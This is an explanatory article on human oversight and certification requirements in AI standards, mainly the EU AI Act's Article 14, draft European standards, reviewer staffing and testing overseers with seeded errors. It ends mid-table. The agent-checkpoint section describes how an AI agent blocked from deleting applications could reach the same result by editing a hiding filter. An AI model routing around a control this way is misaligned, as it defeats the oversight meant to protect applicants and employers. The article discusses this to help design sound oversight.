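# Human Oversight and Third-Party Certification as Requirements in AI Standards

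## What AI standards require and who checks it

An AI standard sets out how an organisation should design, test, run or manage an artificial intelligence system. Governments, intergovernmental organisations and private standards bodies have produced many such standards since 2019, and lawmakers, above all in the European Union, have written some of the standards' requirements into law. Two safeguards recur in these texts. Human oversight means assigning a person, the overseer, to monitor an AI system in use and intervene when it errs or causes harm. Third-party certification is a written statement by an outside body that a system, process or organisation meets a standard.

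Human oversight and third-party certification deal with different failures. A human overseer handles single outputs as they arrive, such as a wrongly refused loan. An outside body periodically examines the system or its maker and judges whether the arrangements are adequate, including those for human oversight. Both safeguards take time and money. The alternative is self-regulation, in which developers write, apply and check the rules themselves. What either safeguard adds to self-regulation depends partly on how precisely the document requiring it is worded and what happens to an organisation that ignores it.

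### Which documents contain the requirements?

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which lists seven requirements, starting with "human agency and oversight". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles a month later and added human oversight by name when it revised them in 2024. In November 2021, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation under which people should, as a rule, not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. These texts state ethical goals and carry no penalties, and an organisation that endorses them decides for itself what they mean in practice.

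Expert committees write voluntary technical standards in precise clauses so that an auditor can check an organisation's conduct against the wording. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), from the two main international standards bodies, covers the management system through which an organisation governs its AI. IEEE 7000 (2021), from the engineers' association IEEE, covers how designers should find and handle ethical concerns. No statute obliges anyone to follow either standard, though a customer can require one by contract. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had 44 published standards in July 2026 and 48 in preparation, including ISO/IEC 42105, which will give guidance on human oversight.

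A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Like an ordinary standard, it is voluntary. But once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, following it creates a legal presumption of compliance, which following an ordinary standard does not. The only example for AI so far is EN 18286, on quality management.

Laws apply to organisations whether or not they have agreed to them. The main example is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules differ by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with minimal or no risk. The strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, which include software for sorting job applicants' CVs and some credit scoring. The Act divides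 the duties between the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

### How did a principle become a legal duty?

Human oversight took five years to go from the expert group's advice to a legal requirement. The 2019 advice was a few paragraphs long and was meant for anyone who develops or uses AI. In February 2020 the Commission's white paper on regulating AI listed human oversight among the requirements that a future law might impose on high-risk applications. The Commission's draft law of April 2021 covered it in a separate article, Article 14, which stayed in the final Act of June 2024 after negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while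 it is in use. Under Article 26, deployers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU AI Act makes providers and deployers responsible for human oversight, whereas the experts' principle did not assign it to anyone. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The legal duty is also narrower than the principle, which was meant for AI systems in general. It covers only high-risk systems, so a program that recommends films falls outside it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid the duty by arguing that a person makes the final decision. Some member states have added their own penalties. Mondaq's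 *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that Italy introduced criminal penalties in September 2026 for failures to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk systems.

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch or how much time the overseer should have for each case. The legislators left these details to technical standards, and the European standard on human oversight is still a draft.

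The 2019 guidelines also brought three terms into wide use, and people often mix them up:

- **Human in the loop**: a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. A bank clerk who has to sign every loan refusal is in the loop.
- **Human on the loop**: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in or reverse the result. A fraud system blocks card payments automatically, and an analyst can unblock them.
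- **Human in command**: a person controls the use of the system as a whole, including when to use it and whether to use it at all. The bank's managers are in command if they can switch the fraud system off.

The experts defined "on the loop" more loosely, to include human intervention during design as well as monitoring in operation. They also accepted that approval of every decision is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. An organisation that claims to have "a human in the loop" may therefore mean any of the three, so it is worth asking what the person can stop.

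### Who does the checking?

The vocabulary of checking is older than AI. An evaluation measures how something behaves, without deciding whether the result is good enough. For example, an engineer might boil an electric kettle ten times and record the temperature of the handle. For an AI system, the result might be the share of wrong answers on a set of test cases.

An audit is a systematic check of evidence against stated criteria. For a kettle, the auditor compares the temperature records, wiring drawings and factory procedures with the clauses of the kettle standard. Audits often draw on evaluations. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that the criteria have been met. Accreditation is the official check that the certification body is itself competent and impartial, and each EU state has a single national accreditation body. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for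 bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

The value of a check can depend on who carries it out. A kettle company testing its own kettle is doing a first-party check. A supermarket chain that sends an inspector before ordering 50,000 kettles is doing a second-party check, because it is a customer with its own interest in the result. A third-party check comes from a laboratory with no stake in the sale, although the kettle company usually pays the laboratory. Audits can be any of these types, but certification, as used here, is always third-party.

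Under EU rules for ordinary electrical goods, a kettle's manufacturer assesses the product, signs a declaration and applies the required CE mark itself, though many shoppers take the mark as proof of independent testing. A German buyer who wants an outside opinion has to look for the optional GS mark. The AI Act has the same structure. It requires a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements, and for many high-risk systems the provider carries this out alone. Only some providers must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. A private certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not replace the conformity assessment.

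### What does a harmonised standard change?

The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for named legal requirements. Its published answers on AI standardisation list ten areas that it has requested, including risk management, human oversight and conformity assessment. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the texts with experts who apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers but do not draft. Each draft goes out for public enquiry, and the national members normally hold a formal vote. The Commission then has to verify that the standard "satisfies the requirements which it aims to cover", a legal test quoted by the European Ombudsman. The presumption of conformity arises only after the Commission has completed this review and cited the standard in the Official Journal.

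The presumption of conformity affects who bears the burden of proof. Suppose two companies sell similar recruitment software, and one has followed a cited standard while the other has used its own method. Both may be acting lawfully. If an authority doubts the first company's product, the authority must disprove conformity. The second company, by contrast, must show from its own documentation that its method meets the AI Act. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, stresses that the presumption is rebuttable and is not automatic approval, and that a standard is only good-practice guidance until it is cited.

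The European Commission's standardisation request also limits the presumption to the legal requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes the benefit of EN 18286 as a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the duty to run a quality management system. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption about human oversight under Article 14. The presumption does not protect deployers either. An employer that buys compliant software and then assigns an untrained overseer has breached its own duty.

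The European Commission believes that the goals and definitions of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of the work, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

One objection to this arrangement is that private bodies end up writing the detail of public law. A non-governmental organisation took this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In a letter during the inquiry, the Ombudsman treated the complaint that the public cannot see JTC 21's agendas and minutes as significant. She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the decision summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*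 (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards in substance, but she urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Access to the texts is also a problem, because the German standards institute DIN (2026) charges at least €173.40 for the draft on AI risk management, so a small firm or a charity has to pay to read a text that may soon have legal effect. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that would make some standards free to read and cut the average time for writing one from about six years to four (Eversheds Sutherland, *Commercially Connected Shorts*, 2026).

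### Where do the EU rules stand?

The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. In October 2025 the bodies adopted emergency measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small drafting group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public enquiry could skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry on such a draft would have to wait for the next version.

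The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the recitals are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but Parliament and Council chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if a standard is still missing.

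The Omnibus also clarifies the transitional rule for existing systems. The high-risk requirements do not cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

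EN 18286 was the first standard adopted. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The Parliament's research service found the rest still in development a week later. The main drafts and the articles they are meant to support are below ("pr" marks a draft).

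| Standard | Subject | Article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft; German public enquiry closed 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft |
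| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft |

With an enquiry on risk management ending only in mid-November, the late 2026 target looks hard to meet for the whole set of standards. The law firm William Fry confirmed on 3 December, in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), that the 2027 and 2028 dates still stand.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points their providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" if standards fail to appear, and these give the same presumption. Until standards or common specifications exist for Article 14, providers and employers must work out what their overseers should do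 from the wording of the Act itself.

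## Deciding where a person must intervene

Specifying human oversight means deciding, before an AI system goes live, which of its mistakes a person must catch, how fast, by what method and with what power to act. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, usefully puts the list of possible harms before the choice of monitoring method. An organisation that starts by appointing a reviewer may later find that the reviewer cannot stop the system or has no time to read its output.

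An employer might use a software tool to score 1,000 job applications a day, with two reviewers to watch it. The company that sells the tool is the provider, and the employer is the deployer. The figures are illustrative, but the legal duties are real because recruitment software is on the AI Act's high-risk list.

### The wording of Article 14

Paragraph 1 of Article 14, *Human Oversight*, requires providers to design systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively. A scoring tool that gives a reviewer a score but no way to open the application being scored would not meet this requirement, even if its scores were accurate.

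Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers both normal use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone who scores below 60 without opening their files. The paragraph emphasizes risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality. Human oversight is required in addition to these, so a provider cannot offer it as a substitute for fixing a known fault.

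Under paragraph 3, the measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify them in advance for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a lock that holds every rejection email until a reviewer releases it, or instruct the employer to read 30 rejected applications a day. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, points out that under Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, some systems also need built-in constraints that they cannot override.

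Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
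- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Commentators disagree on whether these abilities require somebody to be on duty. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of contract penalties for failed oversight, interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that they be present. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, expects a human presence at some point in the process, according to its non-binding guide to the article. The two readings conflict when a system runs overnight in an empty office. Paragraph 3 offers a way to decide, since it ties the oversight measures to the risks. The overseer's absence does no harm if the worst overnight error is a wrong score that nobody acts on before morning, but if the tool sends rejections at 2 a.m., a person who can't override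 it until nine is too late to stop them.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the police, the best-known users of such systems, may be exempt.

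The word "separately" matters because a second checker adds much less protection if they can see the first checker's verdict and tend to go along with it. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). The rule also blocks more true matches, because one refusal is enough. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, again with unrelated mistakes, the pair will block 19% of them.

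### The deployer's staffing duty

Article 14 mostly binds the provider, who can supply a stop button but cannot make sure that anyone is free to press it. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for staffing the oversight. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, lists related tasks that the deployer must perform: follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, make sure that the input data are relevant and representative, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

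Because an employer must follow the instructions for the scoring tool, a vendor's time estimate in them can become almost a staffing rule. If the instructions state that a proper check takes six minutes, an employer that allows its reviewers less than one minute is not using the tool as instructed. If the instructions give no time, the employer has to measure how long a proper check takes. It can avoid this by asking the vendor for the figure before signing. It can also ask how the vendor arrived at the figure, because the provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures.

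### Listing the harms and the time to react

Human oversight now has its own part of the draft standard, prEN 18229-3, but older guides can cite the wrong draft. In February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) still described a single draft, prEN 18229-1, as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE and AESIA also refer to that number. DIN published prEN 18229-3 in English on 7 August 2026 for a public enquiry that closed on 7 October, and the text may still change. According to ETUC, the quality management draft drew 1,288 comments at its enquiry and fell short of the required approval, although the standards bodies adopted that standard a few months later.

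According to the published table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the provider identifies risk scenarios, sets a reaction timeframe for them, then selects and documents the measures. Separate clauses cover overload and conflict, cases where a person cannot intervene in real time, and the review of oversight assignments.

A risk scenario has to be specific enough for someone to recognise it. "Bias" is too vague, but "the tool gives applicants with a career break lower scores than equally qualified applicants without one" is a usable scenario. It also suggests that a reviewer reading one file at a time would not see the problem.

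The reaction time is the interval between when someone could first notice the error and when the harm becomes hard to undo. A person can help only if they can notice the error, judge it and act on it within that time. AESIA's guide gives the example of a smart insulin pump that proposes a wrong dose because of a faulty sensor, where the reaction time ends when the patient injects. For a job application, it ends when the employer sends the rejection email. Holding all rejections for five working days lengthens the reaction time from minutes to a week without any change to the software.

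For the scoring tool, a first list might look like this:

| Scenario | When the harm becomes hard to undo | Where the error is visible |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads a foreign diploma and scores a qualified applicant too low | When the rejection goes out | In the single file |
| The tool cannot open a file format and scores the application zero | When the rejection goes out | In an automatic alert |
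| An update shifts all scores overnight | When the next batch of rejections goes out | In the daily share of rejections |
| Applicants with career breaks score lower as a group | Over weeks, with each filled vacancy | In monthly figures only |

### Choosing the measure

The draft standard has three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Going by the ordinary meaning of the terms, they differ in what prompts a person to look. In a retrospective review, people examine past outputs on a schedule, which suits the career-break scenario because the pattern there takes weeks to appear. In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in when a value crosses a limit, for instance when the share of rejected applications jumps from 80% to 95% in a day. In continuous monitoring, somebody watches throughout, as an air traffic controller does.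 It is the most expensive category and makes sense where harm can follow within seconds or minutes and nobody can write an alert rule that would catch every case.

An alert detects only the problems its rule covers. The misread diploma produces an ordinary low score, which triggers no alert, so only someone who opens the file will find the mistake. An employer that relies on alerts alone is in effect choosing not to look for such errors.

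Some systems act too fast for any of these measures to prevent harm. Software that balances the load on a power grid, for example, may have to react within a fraction of a second. The drafters accept that such systems exist, since they give the technical infeasibility of real-time intervention its own clause. Under AESIA's guide, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the verification and governance have to be. In practice, the provider limits beforehand what the system may do, engineers test those limits before launch, and people check the records afterwards. A provider should not name an overseer for a decision that will be over before the overseer sees it.

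In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight differently, by who does it and what they can change. Their three-layer framework came out of a 2025 seminar in Germany of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. In the real-time layer, an overseer corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist rewrites a faulty AI report on one patient. In the systemic layer, developers or managers monitor the system over many cases and retrain or redesign it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce the law and contracts, for example by ordering retraining after a series of patient complaints.

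The two schemes are compatible, and comparing them reveals gaps. The employer's two reviewers belong to the real-time layer. If the monthly figures show that applicants with career breaks score lower, the reviewers can help individual applicants but cannot fix the model. The vendor has to do that, so the employer needs a named contact there and a contract that obliges the vendor to respond.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition, and a specification should state which one applies. Under handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the overseer must find wrong outputs that look normal. At the third level, which they call synergy, the overseer corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones unchanged, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. An overseer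 trained for handover will not necessarily detect errors, so an employer that has bought oversight for handover should not claim that it provides error detection.

The international counterpart of the European draft is ISO/IEC 42105, a guidance document that was still in preparation in July. Its ballot opened on 24 November 2025, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), and DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists 16 February 2026 as the end of the German comment period. ISO/IEC 42105 will contain only recommendations, so it is a poor basis for a certificate. prEN 18229-3 contains requirements as well as guidance, and an annex links its clauses to the AI Act, because the European Commission asked for a standard that covers every element of Article 14, with verifiable criteria where applicable. However, its readers are mainly organisations that place AI systems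 on the market or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. An employer that buys its software may find the international text closer to its own situation.

### Naming the overseer and granting the powers

An HR department cannot be an overseer, because Article 26 refers to natural persons. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work by Sterz and co-authors. The person needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. Training mainly addresses knowledge. The other conditions depend on the employer's arrangements, which can work against the overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward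 people for accepting outputs quickly. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing series from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists sufficient time for review and fair working conditions among the things organisations should provide.

Adding a person does not always improve oversight. Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on a hiring case with two formally designated overseers and found a risk that each would rely on the other. The scoring tool's two reviewers face the same risk. The employer can reduce it by making one reviewer responsible for rejections near the cut-off and the other for the random sample, and by naming a manager to settle disagreements.

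The draft standard has separate clauses for four powers. Applied to the scoring tool, they come down to these abilities:

- **Disregard**: the reviewer sets the score aside and reads the application as if it had none.
- **Override**: the reviewer replaces the tool's result, moving an applicant from "reject" to "interview".
- **Reverse**: the reviewer undoes a result that has already taken effect, withdrawing a rejection and putting the applicant back in the running.
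- **Bring to a safe state**: the reviewer stops the tool in a way that does no further harm. Applications then wait for a person. They do not drop out because they have no score.

Reviewers may be unable in practice to use the powers that the software gives them. Gaube and colleagues make intervention depend on the overseer's permission, skill and willingness, and on whether the action is feasible without excessive burden. If accepting a score takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, tired reviewers will accept more scores. Reviewers may also avoid the stop button, because 1,000 applications a day keep arriving while the tool is halted, and a reviewer reprimanded for the missed deadlines is unlikely to press it again. The employer should therefore decide in advance who may extend the deadlines.

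### When the person's part is only nominal

All of this can exist on paper while the reviewer only clicks "accept". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement, classifies such a person as a human in the loop in form only, who provides no meaningful oversight. On its definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. The paper also argues that an overseer, as such, is never a necessary link in the ordinary chain of decisions, which would make every overseer a human on the loop. This is narrower than the Act, which warns about automation bias particularly in systems that advise human decision-makers. The difference is smaller if the overseer is a role rather than an individual, as Gaube and colleagues suggest, because a recruiter can then use the tool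 to decide and also watch it for errors.

Even before the AI Act, nominal human involvement was not enough under EU data protection law. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions necessary for a contract and for decisions that a law authorises, but the person can normally still demand human intervention. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this approach in guidelines of 2018, which call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

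The Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies banks with scores predicting whether a customer will repay. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency how it had calculated her score and received only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were also concerned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

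The judgment leaves open how much reliance is "strong". An employer can at least record how often reviewers depart from the score, how long they keep a file open, and whether they open it at all. A low rate of departures proves little alone, because the tool may be right most of the time. Tests with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose, can show whether reviewers agree with the tool because it is right or because they defer to it.

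For systems that decide about individuals, Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, and a rejected applicant can invoke it today. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. That holds for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, whose duties do not apply yet, but not for decisions covered by Article 22.

### The staffing calculation

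Suppose a fair check of one application takes six minutes, including reading the CV and letter, comparing them with the job's requirements and looking at the score. The number of reviewers needed is the number of cases per day times the minutes per case, divided by each reviewer's productive minutes per day. Checking 1,000 applications in a day takes 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the employer needs 16.7 reviewers, rounded up to 17. If each of them is away one working day in seven for leave, illness or training, the employer must have 20 on staff.

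The employer's two reviewers have 12 hours between them, which leaves 43 seconds per application. Faas and colleagues allowed even less time in workshops with four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer that the system was likely to get wrong. The workshops recorded what participants thought of their methods, not how many errors each method caught, so they support selective checking as a way to organise the work but don't show how accurate it is.

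Two reviewers who spend six minutes on each application finish 120 a day, so holding every rejection until a person has read the file would add up to 880 files a day to the backlog. Having the tool write summaries that reviewers can read in 43 seconds would not help, because the summaries would probably repeat the misread diploma. The employer has to hire more reviewers, change what the tool does, or read fewer files and accept the consequences. The table compares four designs and assumes that the tool rejects 800 of the 1,000 applicants.

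| Design | Applications a person sees | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every application in full | 1,000 | 100 | 17 |
| Read every rejected application in full | 800 | 80 | 14 |
| Let the tool reject only for a missing licence; confirm 600 such cases at 30 seconds each and read the other 400 in full | 1,000 | 45 | 8 |
| Read a selection of rejected applications | 120 | 12 | 2 |

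Limiting the review to rejections saves only three people and leaves wrongly favoured applicants to the interviewers, who may not catch them. Under the licence design, the tool no longer judges quality and rejects applicants only for lacking a licence, which a person can check quickly. This design works only if the vacancy requires a licence and many applicants lack one.

Two reviewers can carry out only the selective design. They might read 40 files whose applicants have asked for a human decision, 50 just below the cut-off and 30 chosen at random from all remaining rejections. The random files are the least rewarding to read, but without them the reviewers can't tell whether the tool goes wrong far from the cut-off. With the five-day hold, a reviewer who finds the misread diploma on Wednesday can have Monday's and Tuesday's applications rescored before anyone receives an email. If one reviewer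 falls ill, capacity drops to 60 files. The specification should cover this case, for example by having the tool keep scoring but send no rejections.

Under this design, the tool also rejects 680 people a day without a human reading their applications. The employer has a human on the loop, so it should not tell applicants that a recruiter reviews each application. It also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Consent is a weak basis, because job applicants can hardly refuse. Necessity for a contract is more promising, since the 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a post may have to sift them automatically. Before the tool goes live, the employer's lawyers should decide whether 1,000 applications a day across many posts is comparable.

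### Checkpoints for AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps that it chooses itself, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Suppose the employer replaces the scoring tool with an agent that takes eight steps per application, such as opening the file, looking up the diploma and comparing it with the vacancy. That makes 8,000 actions a day. Two reviewers who had to approve every action would have about five seconds for each, which is too short to find out what the action is.

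The alternative is a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves. Whether an action needs one depends on how much time a person has to react. When the agent opens a file or drafts a note, a person can correct the result later, so a log is enough. Sending an email or permanently deleting a record leaves no time to react, so approval has to come first. The recruitment agent therefore needs a checkpoint before it rejects anyone, contacts a former employer or changes its scoring criteria. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes a similar approach in its January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI, which asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, in particular before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

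Coding agents, which write and run software, already have such controls. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, matches them with the abilities in Article 14. A release gate, where a person decides whether the agent's work goes out, corresponds to disregarding or overriding an output. An interrupt key, a command that returns the session to an earlier state, and a setting that lets administrators prevent users from switching off permission requests correspond to intervening and stopping. Most coding tools are not high-risk systems, so these controls are good practice and not a legal duty. The mapping is also limited because rewinding a session does not recall a message the agent has already sent.

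A poorly designed checkpoint can fail even when the approver is careful, because the agent may be able to reach the same result by another route. An agent barred from deleting applications, for example, may still be able to edit the filter that hides them. The block should therefore sit outside the agent, for example in a mail server that refuses to send a rejection until a reviewer releases it. This is the kind of constraint recital 73 describes when it refers to limits that the system cannot override. A written instruction to ask first is weaker, because the agent has to comply with it each time.

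The approver also needs enough information to judge the batch. Releasing 800 rejections with a single button is a checkpoint, but for the applicants it comes close to the nominal involvement that does not satisfy Article 22. The checkpoint is more useful if the approver first reads the day's 120 selected files and can hold the whole batch when those files reveal a pattern.

Even well-placed checkpoints may miss errors that arise when several agents pass work to one another. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible, and that they may need containment, meaning guardrails that people set before the agents start. For the recruitment agent, containment could mean read-only access to the personnel database, a daily limit on outgoing messages and no access to social media profiles. The reviewers can then check those limits thoroughly before launch and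 after every change.

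## Testing whether the overseer catches errors

The employer in the recruitment example has named two reviewers, chosen which 120 files they read each day and given them the power to hold rejections, but it does not yet know whether they notice wrong scores. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They also warn that overseers can introduce errors. A test therefore has to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer catches and corrects, and the wrongful override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer changes to wrong ones.

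### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the possible tests on a scale from checklists to empirical studies. It is a position paper and reports no experiment.

An auditor with a checklist turns the wording of Article 14 into items to tick off. The paper's examples include a stop button and adequate training for the overseer in what the system can and cannot do. For the scoring tool, an auditor might need a day to read the training records and manual and look at the reviewers' screens.

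A failed checklist item is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the tool has no stop button, the reviewers cannot stop it. A training certificate proves only that a reviewer attended the course, and that reviewer may still accept every score. Langer and colleagues add that a checklist is never complete, because its writers could always include another item on the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

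In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as a screen that shows only the score and one that explains it. These tests provide evidence of what overseers do in practice, but they cost far more because the organisation needs people who can plan and interpret them and has to release the overseers from their normal work. The results also may not transfer to other settings. For example, a detection rate measured in a hospital is a poor guide to how often overseers in a recruitment office will catch errors.

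Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. An employer with two training certificates, a manual and a stop button could pass every item even if its reviewers caught no errors. It makes more sense to base the decision to test on the possible harm. Where a person is the only safeguard against a serious error, the employer should run a test regardless of the checklist result. The misread diploma is such a case, because it triggers no alert.

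The employer should also write down the pass mark before the test. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

### Seeding errors in a test environment

The errors that a system makes by itself are awkward test material, because nobody knows exactly where they are. The tester can avoid this difficulty by seeding errors. In its guide to Article 14, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode for the purpose, which works as follows:

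1. The provider builds the mode into the system and describes it in the technical manual and in the manual for deployers.
2. The deployer prepares a test environment with data and cases like those that the system will handle in real use.
3. The deployer switches the mode on, either before the system goes live or later as a training exercise, and the system produces some wrong outputs deliberately.
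4. The overseer works through the cases and must recognise each wrong output, mark it as wrong and enter the correct one.
5. The deployer analyses the responses to judge whether the overseer relies on the system too much.

In the guide's insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to supply the right dose, not just flag the case. A reviewer who distrusts a score of 40 and replaces it with an equally wrong 45 therefore does not count as having corrected the error.

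AESIA wants the provider to make the error-seeding mode available only in test environments, since in live operation it could cause a real error. For example, if reviewers catch 80% of 60 seeded errors, they miss 12, and in a live hiring system the employer could reject 12 qualified applicants because of its own test.

The provider controls the forced error mode, but the employer should choose the errors, because a vendor has an interest in planting easy ones. A good source is the list of risk scenarios from the specification. Some of the scoring tool's scenarios are not visible in a single file, so they need a different kind of seed:

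| Scenario | What the tester plants | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
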